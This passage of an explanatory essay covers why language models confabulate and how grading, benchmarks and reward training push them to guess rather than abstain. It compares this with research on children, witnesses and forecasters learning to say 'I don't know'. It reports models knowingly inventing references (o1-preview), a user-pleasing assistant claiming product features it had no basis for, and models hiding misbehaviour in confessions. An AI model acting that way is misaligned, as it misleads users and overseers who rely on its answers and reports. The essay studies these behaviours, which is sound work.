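Pretraining produces a base model, which assigns a probability to every piece of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will make some errors even if its training text contains none.

Their proof compares producing statements with the easier task of sorting them. Imagine a list in which half the entries come from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A base model can sort this list if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a cut-off of 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods. If V is the number of valid statements, then

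error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the list sorted wrongly) − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces statements above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in the training text. Learning to predict text pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

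Take a person whose birthday never appeared in training. The model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The cut-off is 1/364, so every date falls below it and is sorted as false. Only the true statement is sorted wrongly, but it makes up half of the list, so the model sorts half the list wrongly. V/E is 1/364 and δ is zero, so the error rate must be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. We would expect this, because a date picked at random is wrong 364 times out of 365.

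A model that assigns a probability of 1/365 to each date accurately represents its uncertainty. But when it has to produce text, it picks one date, and the reader sees only "3 July".

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues use the share of training facts that appear exactly once to estimate how often a base model will face a question like this. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a species she has never seen. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, about 20% of birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the model never saw, so it should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

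The full formula subtracts corrections, which matter unless the training set is large. With a million examples, they lower the guaranteed minimum error rate for a well-calibrated model from 20% to about 8%. With 100 million, they lower it only to about 18%. The formula also assumes the facts follow no pattern, so knowing one person's birthday doesn't help with anyone else's. It is of little use for capital cities, which training texts mention many times and models rarely get wrong.

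Other errors have other causes. Models often invent references to books and articles, although most publications appear in several places online. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work published in *Nature*, suggests that neural networks may simply be worse than databases at storing titles. Errors in counting letters are another example. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted one.

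### Are such errors inevitable?

The proof applies only to models whose probabilities match the training text. A model that always replies "I don't know" never makes a false claim, but it has a very large δ. Kalai and colleagues also describe a program that would never hallucinate because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says that it doesn't know.

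Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue instead that hallucination is inevitable for every computable model. In one proof, they list all models and all questions, and define the right answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the right answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on. Every model then gets at least one question wrong. But this proof counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and another, about predicting whether a computer program will ever stop, allows only "yes" or "no". These proofs show that no model can answer every question correctly, but not that a model must make things up when it can't.

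Exam-like incentives can't be the whole cause of confabulation, because a base model produces false dates before anyone has graded its answers. No reward for answering has shaped these early errors, so they are neither bluffing nor learned guessing. Grading could only explain why later training fails to remove them or adds more.

### Tests that favour a guess

Binary grading favours guessing in tests of models just as it does in exams. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to compare their models, from prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including tests of multiple-choice science questions (GPQA), programming problems (SWE-bench) and very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam).

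In the tenth, WildBench, a language model gives replies to real users a score out of 10. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

The effect on rankings can be large. In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues asked two OpenAI models 4,326 short factual questions, once without mentioning the scoring and once with an instruction never to abstain.

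| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told never to abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the prompt didn't mention scoring, o4-mini answered more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but also gave more than three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost a point, GPT-5-mini would have scored about −5 per 100 questions and o4-mini about −56.

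GPT-5-mini also seems to have chosen well which questions to skip. It was right on 43% of the questions it initially chose to answer. When told never to abstain, it gave about 6 more right answers per 100 questions and 56 more wrong ones, so only about 9% of its extra guesses were right. Training can evidently teach a model to abstain when in doubt, even though accuracy scores make such a model look worse.

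Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard that discards an answer if a second attempt by the same model contradicts it. With Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% of questions but also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. A company that cared only about accuracy would reject the safeguard.

### Does training use the same grading?

In OpenAI's summary of the research, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but argue that evaluations encourage guessing. One way this can happen is through selection. Developers try out different data, training methods and versions of a model, and keep those that score well on benchmarks. This can favour models that guess, even if no individual model learns anything about exams.

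Rewards can also act on a model directly through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. For mathematics and programming, developers often use an automatic check that, like binary grading, gives one point for a correct result and nothing otherwise. Suppose a model tries a question ten times, getting it right once, wrong eight times and abstaining once. Training reinforces the correct guess and treats the abstention no better than the wrong answers. If all ten attempts score zero, the model learns nothing from that question under methods that compare the attempts with one another. The habit of guessing would therefore come from questions where guessing sometimes works and carry over to questions where it never does.

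In training on human preferences, people compare replies, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Someone who can't check a date may prefer a reply that gives one, much as an examiner may reward a fluent bluff. But raters can also prefer honest replies, and OpenAI's published guidelines rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Companies rarely publish their exact rewards, so we can't assume that these match the scoring of public benchmarks.

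### What happens to abstention and calibration

The most direct evidence comes from comparing models before and after reward training. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained models on mathematics with ordinary rewards for correct answers, then gave them problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. The training could reduce the rate at which models declined to answer by more than 80%. The rewards taught the models to produce a result without teaching them anything false about mathematics.

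*AbstentionBench* (2025), by Kirichenko and colleagues, supports the same conclusion with a wider range of questions, including ones with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Fine-tuning for reasoning made models an average of 24% worse at abstaining. This is weaker evidence about rewards, because the reasoning models in that comparison had learned largely by imitating written examples of reasoning. Examples that nearly always end in an answer may also teach models to guess.

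Post-training can also worsen calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points for the base model and 7.4 after post-training. GPT-4 is now an old model, and one company's before-and-after comparison doesn't show which step of post-training caused the change.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, examined the training steps separately in four families of small open models. Between learning from example replies and training on preferences, the models' confidence in their multiple-choice answers rose by about 9 percentage points relative to their accuracy, which hardly changed. But their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. A single correction that reduced all the models' probabilities in the same way removed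 most of the extra overconfidence.

Preference training had therefore raised these models' confidence in right and wrong answers alike, without making them worse at telling the two apart. That looks more like a person who starts saying "definitely" instead of "probably" than one who can no longer notice mistakes. The same training also improved all four families' scores on open questions when the prompt stated a penalty for errors. So reward training doesn't always make models guess more recklessly, and its effect on confidence in one kind of test may not predict when a model abstains in another.

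### Stating the penalty in the question

If models guess because they expect binary grading, telling them about a penalty for wrong answers should change their behaviour. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with different scoring rules. In one condition, a right answer earned a point, a wrong one lost eight and a refusal scored zero, so a model should answer only if it was at least 89% sure.

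The table shows average scores per question on GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions. A model that always refused would have scored zero.

| Model | Not told the rule | Told the rule | Guided through separate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −3.34 | −3.21 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.89 | −2.50 | −0.41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −2.96 | −2.72 | −2.13 |
| o3-mini | −1.69 | −1.74 | −0.52 |
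| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.68 | −1.41 | −0.23 |

Telling the models the scoring rule helped little. In an extreme version, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so there was no reason to answer any question. The six models without special reasoning training still refused only 6% to 42% of the questions.

Wu and colleagues then replaced the science questions with a pure gamble, in which the models could pick one of four options or decline. Under the same extreme rule, the models declined 93% to 99% of the time. They could evidently work out what such a rule implied, but didn't apply it while also answering a question. They did better when the researchers split the task into three separate prompts, in which the model answered, then estimated its confidence, then decided whether the gamble was worth taking. Even so, every model in the table would have done better by always refusing.

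The models also made the opposite mistake of not answering when answering would have raised their expected score. In one reply, a model estimated a 95% chance of being right but treated the possible loss of eight points as a reason not to answer, even though the expected gain was 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points. Some models declined to answer even when a wrong answer had no penalty.

Later studies found much the same with newer models. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that several frontier models almost never abstained, even when penalties were so extreme that frequent abstention was clearly best. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 models with penalties of up to 100 points. At the maximum penalty, a model should answer only if it is about 99% sure. A good model may be justified in having that much confidence on some of the questions,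 which were school-level arithmetic problems, but the same confidence would be much harder to defend on medical or graduate-level science questions.

Kalai and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 responded more clearly, abstaining more as the stated threshold rose. When each error lost one point, telling the models about the rule raised Grok 4's score per question from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still made so many errors that they would have scored higher by not answering at all.

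### More abstention without more attention to the stakes

An increase in abstention doesn't prove that a model is following the rule. Moon gave small open models questions with different thresholds, with and without an extra line telling them to reply only with their answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average abstention rate across 12 versions of the models.

| Prompt | No rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
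|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a large effect, even when there was no penalty. The threshold had almost no effect, and without the extra line the models abstained slightly less when the rule became stricter. For about 40% of the questions, no consistent threshold could explain one model's decisions, such as declining to answer at 50% but answering at 75%.

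Moon then told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so they didn't have to estimate their confidence. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the average response was 0.04. This scale gives low scores to models that respond gradually, and some models also seemed to weigh their own view of the answer alongside the stated probability. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded to the threshold when told the probability, but hardly changed how often they abstained on their own answers. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap between gambling and question answering.

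Large models can also err towards caution. Moon notes that in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of multiple-choice questions when the instructed confidence threshold was 10%. Each question had four options, so even a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right, and the model should have answered every question.

Kumaran and colleagues found that the confidence models stated in words predicted abstention in all four models they tested, even after accounting for the probability each model gave its answer. A model may therefore decline the questions it is least sure of, while how many it declines depends more on the prompt's wording than on the size of the penalty. Koriat and Goldsmith's students, by contrast, required much more confidence before answering when the penalty for a wrong answer was larger.

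The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because the students could lose real money, while a model loses nothing when a prompt deducts eight imaginary points. A model that guesses strategically might ignore the points and keep doing whatever was rewarded in training. But it should then ignore the points in a pure gamble too, and the models in Wu and colleagues' study didn't. Their behaviour fits a habit of answering questions better than a calculation about whether answering is worthwhile.

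### Is "bluffing" the right word?

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who bluff with specific answers. A model that answers "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn" sounds more certain than it has reason to be. In their view, models are always taking a test, whereas people learn outside school that making up a birthday soon leads to embarrassment.

The analogy doesn't establish that the model has a sign of doubt each time it guesses, or that the prospect of a reward affects its choice at that moment. The *Nature* version of the paper relies less on the comparison to bluffing and describes hallucination as an unintended result of training and evaluation.

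In *ChatGPT Is Bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) prefer the term "bullshit", which they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt held that a liar cares about the truth enough to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Hicks and colleagues call speech without concern for the truth soft bullshit, and call it hard bullshit if the speaker also wants to mislead the audience about what he is doing. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because its designers built it to produce convincing text. Whether it also produces hard bullshit depends on whether we can attribute intentions to it.

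This avoids having to prove an intention to deceive. But it describes a base model better than a finished chatbot, because post-training often rewards correct answers and sometimes abstention. Most of the questions GPT-5-mini skipped were ones it would have got wrong, which is hard to reconcile with complete indifference to the truth. One could reply that the model only imitates concern for the truth, but then "indifferent" would describe what the system is without predicting how it will behave.

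Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned indifference into something measurable. They estimated what a model believed from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice options, and compared this with what it told the user. Their index is

1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. It is near 1 when a model's claims have nothing to do with its beliefs. A systematic liar, who always says the opposite of what he believes, scores 0, because his claims still depend on the truth.

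Training on human feedback raised the index. In one test, a shopping assistant sometimes lacked information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted. Training it to please users made it much more likely to claim that the product had the feature. Its multiple-choice answers didn't show a matching change in belief, so the training had mainly changed what it said.

This result is closer to bluffing than a wrong birthday is, because it shows a gap between two measurements of the same model and ties it to a reward. It still doesn't show that the assistant chose to mislead anyone, since an automatic sales pitch would produce the same index as a deliberate one. The multiple-choice prompt may have triggered one learned response and the customer's question another, with nothing in the model comparing the two.

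That possibility, learned guessing, fits models' weak response to stated penalties and the large effect of small changes in wording, and it does not require models to have any intention. It is harder to refute than the other explanations, since almost any behaviour could be a habit shaped by training. It would be hard to defend if models regularly noticed that they lacked an answer, considered admitting it and then decided to invent one.

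### When a model's reasoning admits the guess

Something like this does occasionally appear in the reasoning that models write before they answer. For its *o1 System Card* (2024), OpenAI used another model to search o1-preview's reasoning for signs of deception, which flagged 0.79% of responses. About half of these, or 0.38% of all responses, were what OpenAI called intentional hallucinations, where the reasoning suggested that the model was aware the information was wrong. Most occurred when users asked for articles, websites or books and the model, unable to look them up, made up plausible examples.

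These cases fit the definition of bluffing most fully, because doubt appears in the reasoning before the answer and the model then writes the answer as if it had a source. We can't use them to estimate what share of confabulation is bluffing, because the search targeted deception and would have missed ordinary mistakes whose reasoning showed no doubt. Written reasoning can also leave out what drives an answer, or include doubts that have no effect on it. A model that has learned to supply references on request may do so by habit, even after writing that it has none.

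OpenAI has also trained a model to report such behaviour afterwards. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues had a version of GPT-5 answer a request and then write a separate confession about whether it had followed its instructions. Another model judged the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault never reduced the reward for the original answer, which removed the usual incentive to hide a guess.

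The model often confessed when it had made something up or broken a rule. Averaged across the tests, it misbehaved and then failed to confess in only 4.4% of cases. Training made the confessions somewhat more honest, but it wasn't the only reason the model admitted faults.

A confession shows that a model can identify a problem after answering, but not that it recognised the problem while answering. A student who rereads her essay may notice that she had no source for a date she sincerely believed when she wrote it. The model may likewise be judging its finished answer as it would judge anyone else's. A reward for confessing could also encourage it to describe an honest mistake as a deliberate guess.

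Joglekar and colleagues found that when the model didn't confess, it was usually confused about whether it had done anything wrong, and was seldom trying to hide it. Removing the penalty for honesty can't make a model admit an error it hasn't noticed. To find out whether the guesses it did admit were bluffs, researchers would need to detect the model's doubt before it answers, then change the reward for answering and see whether those guesses disappear first.

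## What helps people admit ignorance at the right times?

Penalising wrong answers or warning people that some items are invented makes them more willing to say "I don't know". But someone who says it to every question avoids false claims and helps nobody. A useful intervention reduces false answers, preserves most correct ones, and still works on questions people have not practised.

### Children who answer nonsense

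Adults often ask children questions that the adults could answer themselves, such as what kind of animal is in a picture. Children learn from this that adults expect an answer. *Is a jumper angrier than a tree?* (Waterman, Blades and Spencer, 2001) describes a 1980 study in which Hughes and Grieve asked children nonsensical questions. The children tried to answer without asking what the questions meant.

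The form of a question affects whether people admit ignorance. In an experiment by Waterman and colleagues, five- and six-year-olds answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a box louder than a knee?" but said they didn't know when asked where circles live. Earhart, La Rooy and colleagues (2014) note in *An Examination of "Don't Know" Responses in Forensic Interviews with Children* that when the researchers later asked which questions were silly, the children picked out 92% of the nonsensical yes-or-no ones. They could tell that the questions made no sense, but either didn't check before answering or answered anyway. Language models similarly explained invented terms that they rejected when asked directly.

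Children also guess more when an answer is easy to produce. Brubacher, Poole and Dickinson (2015), in *The use of ground rules in investigative interviews with children*, describe an experiment in which Rohwer, Kloo and Perner hid a toy in a box and asked children what it was. Children who had seen no toys beforehand nearly always admitted they didn't know. Among children who had seen two toys before one of them was hidden, the younger ones guessed 70% of the time and the six- and seven-year-olds 6% of the time.

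### Permission, practice and feedback

Police officers and social workers who interview child witnesses often begin by saying that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. Brubacher and colleagues reviewed 15 experiments in which only some of the children were told this. In two experiments with children aged five or younger, simply telling them had no effect. In another, children aged six to ten who were told said "I don't know" more often, but their accuracy did not improve.

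A fuller explanation worked better. In one experiment, three- to five-year-olds spent 20 minutes watching a fox puppet in situations where he should say "I don't know". They later said "I don't know" more often and answered a larger share of questions correctly.

Practice also reduced errors, but it could teach children to say "I don't know" too often. Gee, Gregory and Pipe asked children aged 9 to 13 practice questions such as "Is my middle name Barbara or Jane?" and praised them for admitting that they didn't know. In the later interview, these children gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. In a second experiment, the researchers also encouraged children to answer the practice questions they could, and errors fell without a drop in right answers. Saywitz and Moan-Hardie found the same pattern in seven-year-olds. A child who practises only on unanswerable questions can get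 them all right by always saying "I don't know", but a mixture makes the child decide which questions they can answer.

Children also do better when they have a reason to be careful and get feedback on their answers. Roebers and colleagues showed a film to children aged six to eight and to adults, and questioned them about it three weeks later. The most accurate group could say "don't know", earned tokens for right answers and lost tokens for wrong ones, and got feedback after every question. The least accurate group had to answer everything. In a later experiment that separated the tokens from the feedback, the combination worked best.

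Studies disagree about how many right answers young children lose when they are told to say "I don't know" if they don't know the answer. Waterman and Blades (2011), in *Helping children correctly say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions*, interviewed six- and eight-year-olds about an event in their classroom. The instructions led the six-year-olds to say "I don't know" to more of the unanswerable questions without reducing their right answers to the others. But McWilliams, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Don't know responding in young maltreated children*, tested 301 maltreated children aged four to seven on videos they had watched, and found that instructions reduced wrong answers but also clearly reduced right ones. Having children say aloud that they would follow the instructions did not help.

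The children in that study also became less likely to correct a false detail in a question, even when the interviewer had told them to correct mistakes. This is a loss because "there wasn't a dog" gives an interviewer more information than "I don't know". Lewis, Lamb and colleagues (2020) found in *Developmental Differences in Children's Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules* that under suggestive questioning, children who corrected the interviewer were more accurate, while those who gave non-committal answers were less accurate.

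The effect of practice carries over to a new topic, at least for a short time, since children practise on questions about the interviewer's name or dog and then answer questions about something they experienced. *Ground Rules in Forensic Interviews*, a thesis from New Zealand, found that making the practice more like the interview made no difference to how children used the "I don't know" rule. But it is hard to say how much practice matters by itself, because the experiments that included it also tended to use live events and longer delays. This is one reason Brubacher and colleagues did not pool the results.

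The evidence from real interviews is less encouraging. Earhart and colleagues compared 38 interviews about alleged sexual abuse in which the interviewer had told the child to say "I don't know" when appropriate with 38 similar interviews without that instruction. Children said "I don't know" about equally often in both, and none of them had practised. Interviewers also rejected nearly 30% of these answers, usually by asking again in a way that made guessing more likely, and children often then gave an answer.

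### A few minutes of training for adults

Adult witnesses also answer questions about things they never saw. Scoboria, Memon and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Responding to Questioning Using a Brief Retrieval Training*, showed 54 students a film of a burglary. They then spent two to four minutes teaching half the students to ask themselves what they remembered, where the memory came from and how sure they were. Everyone answered ten questions about things in the film and ten about things not in it, such as where the robbers said they were going. In a second study, 50 other students watched the film, and the researchers told half of them only that some questions might not have an answer.

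| Average out of ten questions | Untrained | Trained | Unwarned | Warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Not in the film** | | | | |
| False answer | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| "Don't know" | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Said it wasn't in the film | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| **In the film** | | | | |
| Right answer | 4.6 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Wrong answer | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| "Don't know" | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

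Training reduced false answers about things that weren't in the film by a third, without significantly reducing right answers. The warning made people say "don't know" more often, but it barely reduced false answers.

It is less clear whether the trained students became better at judging what they knew. If we count every attempt to answer as a claim, their sensitivity (d′) was 1.40, compared with 1.32 for the untrained students, and their criterion (c) was +0.13, compared with −0.13. By this measure, training mostly made them more cautious, though their caution seems to have been selective. On questions about things in the film, they attempted fewer answers than the untrained students, and about three-quarters of the difference consisted of wrong answers, compared with under a third for the warned group. With about 25 students per group, these last differences could easily be due to chance.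 The researchers also did not test whether the training still worked on another day or for another event.

Interviewers can also ask what a person means by "I don't know", since they may have forgotten or the thing they were asked about may not have been there. *The effects of interviewer instructions and interviewee motivation* (Fisico, 2009) found that asking this produced more answers. Accuracy rose on unanswerable questions but fell on answerable ones, perhaps because some people who had been right to hold back then guessed.

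### Feedback on confidence

Calibration training is meant to make people's stated confidence match how often they are right. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, had people make 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and training with only three sessions produced the same pattern. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, report that the average overconfidence of 12 trained people fell from 6.3 to 2.0 percentage points on questions of moderate difficulty. The training helped modestly with several related tasks and not at all with two others. Training on general questions has carried over only slightly to questions about petroleum engineering.

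Such quick learning suggests that people made a simple adjustment, such as saying 70% where they would once have said 80%. This can still help them decide when to abstain. When people say they are 90% sure, they are typically right only about 75% of the time. If an exam awards one point for a correct answer and deducts four for an error, a student should answer only if he is at least 80% sure. If he answers when he feels 90% sure but has only a 75% chance of being right, his expected score is 0.75 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25 points. Once he has learned that such answers are right only 75% of the time, he will leave the question blank, though he still can't tell which quarter of these answers are wrong.

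What people learn about their own accuracy depends on the kind of feedback they get. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Showing them how well their probabilities had matched events improved their calibration, but only telling them what had happened had very little effect. Stone and Opel (2000) trained people to judge slides of artworks. Feedback on their confidence improved their calibration, but they needed to learn more about the art to get better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

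Weather forecasters state the chance of rain as a number and soon find out whether it rained. Murphy and Winkler (1977) found that American forecasters' probabilities closely matched how often it rained. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981) found that doctors greatly overestimated the chance that patients with a cough had pneumonia. Doctors get less regular feedback, but they may also have erred on the safe side because missing a case of pneumonia is dangerous. Forecasters can also start from computer predictions and rainfall records, so the comparison doesn't prove that feedback made the difference.

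From 2011 to 2015, thousands of volunteers in forecasting tournaments estimated the chances of political and economic events around the world for a research agency of the US intelligence services. Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned some of them to a short course on reasoning about probabilities, which taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened. The course improved both their calibration and their resolution, which is how well they separated events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

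Chang and colleagues (2016) found that training of less than an hour improved accuracy by 6% to 11% over the four years of the tournament. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between each forecast and the outcome. The training therefore carried over to new questions, although these were all in the same field. But the volunteers had chosen to spend months on forecasting and received regular scores, so the training might help other people less.

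### Stating certainty with every answer

Teachers can build similar feedback into exams. In certainty-based marking, which Tony Gardner-Medwin developed at University College London, students choose one of three levels of certainty for each answer.

| Certainty | Points if right | Points if wrong | Best choice if the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 | below 67% |
| Medium | 2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
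| High | 3 | −6 | above 80% |

If an answer has a probability q of being right, the expected scores for the three levels are

low: q

medium: 2q − 2(1 − q) = 4q − 2

high: 3q − 6(1 − q) = 9q − 6

If q is a student's chance of being right, medium certainty has a higher expected score than low when 4q − 2 is greater than q, or when q is above 2/3. High has a higher expected score than medium when q is above 4/5. A student who is 90% sure can expect 2.1 points by choosing high and 0.9 by choosing low, while one who is 50% sure can expect to gain half a point by choosing low and lose 1.5 by choosing high. Students therefore get the highest expected score by reporting their certainty honestly.

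Students never gain by leaving an answer blank under the scheme, because a wrong answer at low certainty loses no marks. This encourages them to label a guess as a guess instead of withholding it.

Gardner-Medwin and Gahan (2003) found that medical students who had practised with the scheme used the three certainty levels sensibly in exams. This does not show that practice made them better calibrated, since they might have done as well at the start. Bol, Hacker and colleagues (2005) tested practice more directly by having some students estimate their scores on quizzes during a course. These students were no better calibrated on the final exam than students who had not practised. But they estimated whole scores rather than their certainty about each answer, and their marks didn't depend on the estimates, so certainty-based marking may still work better.

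### Thinking of reasons against one's answer

People may be overconfident because they think mainly of evidence for the answer they have chosen. To test this, Koriat and colleagues gave 73 volunteers general knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers answered ten questions normally, and before answering ten others they wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each option. In a second experiment, 200 people chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each.

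The table compares each group's normal answers with those it gave when listing reasons. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of right answers, in percentage points.

| Reasons | Right answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All for and against both options | 62.9% → 66.9% | 72.0% → 69.7% | 9.1 → 2.8 |
| One for the chosen answer | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 9.8 → 9.4 |
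| One against it | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 7.4 → 5.2 |
| One of each | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 6.7 → 5.7 |

Listing all the reasons, without any feedback, reduced overconfidence about as much as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training had. Writing a reason for the chosen answer changed almost nothing, presumably because people think of such reasons anyway. Writing a reason against it improved calibration slightly but significantly. Extra effort can't explain the improvement, because thinking of a supporting reason takes effort too.

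People found it hard to argue against their own answers. Koriat and colleagues had to exclude 11 of the 66 people in the group asked to do this because they wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. Asking people to write one reason for their answer and one against it did not reliably help, and the reason against often just qualified the reason for.

The method may not help people identify which answers to withhold. When people listed all their reasons, their confidence correlated strongly with the strength of the first reason they gave for their choice (.66) but was unrelated to the strength of reasons against it. Koriat and colleagues suggest that listing contradicting reasons lowers confidence in general, but that people still rely on supporting reasons to decide which answers to trust most. Resolution improved when people listed all their reasons, but not significantly.

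Asking for too many reasons can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently showed more hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once one knows it. Participants apparently took the difficulty of the task as a sign that the outcome had been inevitable.

### Answering to an audience

People may also judge more carefully if they expect to explain their judgments. Tetlock and Kim (1987) had people read someone's answers to a personality questionnaire and predict that person's other answers. Those who knew before reading that they would have to justify their impressions made more accurate predictions, and their confidence better matched their accuracy. People who learned this only after reading the answers did not benefit.

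An audience can also make people less honest about their doubts. In a review, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking mainly when the audience's views are unknown and the audience cares about accuracy and how people reached their judgement. If people know the audience's view, they often move towards it. An examiner who expects an answer, or an interviewer who rejects "I don't know", may therefore encourage bluffing.

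Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) spent ten months testing accountability with more than a thousand forecasters. Forecasters held accountable in any way were more accurate than those who weren't. Accountability for results helped more than accountability for good reasoning, and the difference grew over time. This seems to conflict with the earlier review, but forecasters in a tournament regularly learn how they did and can change their methods, which people can't do in a single laboratory session.

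### Offering "don't know" in surveys

Giving survey respondents a chance to say they have no opinion greatly reduces false claims. Bishop and colleagues (1980) asked Americans about the "Public Affairs Act" of 1975, which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion, but far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had one.

People can admit ignorance without losing many right answers. Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2008) gave people a political knowledge quiz and asked those who had said "don't know" for their best guess. The guesses were no better than chance. However, the answers that students withheld in exams that penalized wrong answers were often right.

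*Political and affective polarisation in a democracy in crisis* notes that a "don't know" option attracts people who want to finish quickly as well as people who don't know the answer. The researchers therefore let people skip questions in their Spanish survey but didn't show the option. In later surveys, which *The dynamics of political and affective polarisation* describes, they offered it only for questions that required specific knowledge.

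People differ in how readily they guess. In a test of professionals' knowledge of autism, *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the "Don't Know" Response Option* found that those with more experience tended to guess more often instead of choosing "don't know". Small differences in wording can also change how often people say they don't know. Medical researchers sometimes ask patients in a trial which treatment they think they received. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* compares two trials in which 60% and 99% of patients said they didn't know, and argues that the patients were about equally ignorant in both.

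### More caution or better judgement?

The table sorts the interventions by what they seem to change most.

| Intervention | Main effect | Fewer false answers? | Right answers lost? | Works on new material? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't know" option | Caution | Yes | Few, in political quizzes | Unknown |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | Caution | Sometimes | Sometimes | No effect in real interviews |
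| Practice on unanswerable questions only | Caution | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the short term |
| Practice on both kinds of question | Probably better judgement | Yes | Few or none | Yes, in the short term |
| Brief training for witnesses | Unclear | Yes | Few, if any | Unknown |
| Calibration feedback | More realistic confidence | Not tested | Not tested | Slightly |
| Listing reasons against | Lower confidence | Not tested | Not tested | Unknown |
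| Certainty-based marking | Unclear | Unclear | No reason to withhold | Unknown |
| Accountability | Better judgement, in some conditions | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, in forecasting |
| Forecasting training | Better judgement | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, in the same field |

The strongest evidence that training improves judgement comes from the forecasting tournaments, which were large, assigned people at random and measured resolution separately from calibration. But forecasters had to give a probability for each question they took on, and most calibration studies also required an answer to every question, so we don't know whether the trained people would abstain at the right times.

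Practice with both answerable and unanswerable questions directly tests whether children abstain when they should. Children who practised this way made fewer errors without giving fewer right answers. They may have learned to notice when they didn't know, or only that they were allowed to act on doubts they already had. To find out which, researchers would need to ask children how sure they were of each answer before and after the practice.

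## How could models be trained to abstain at the right times?

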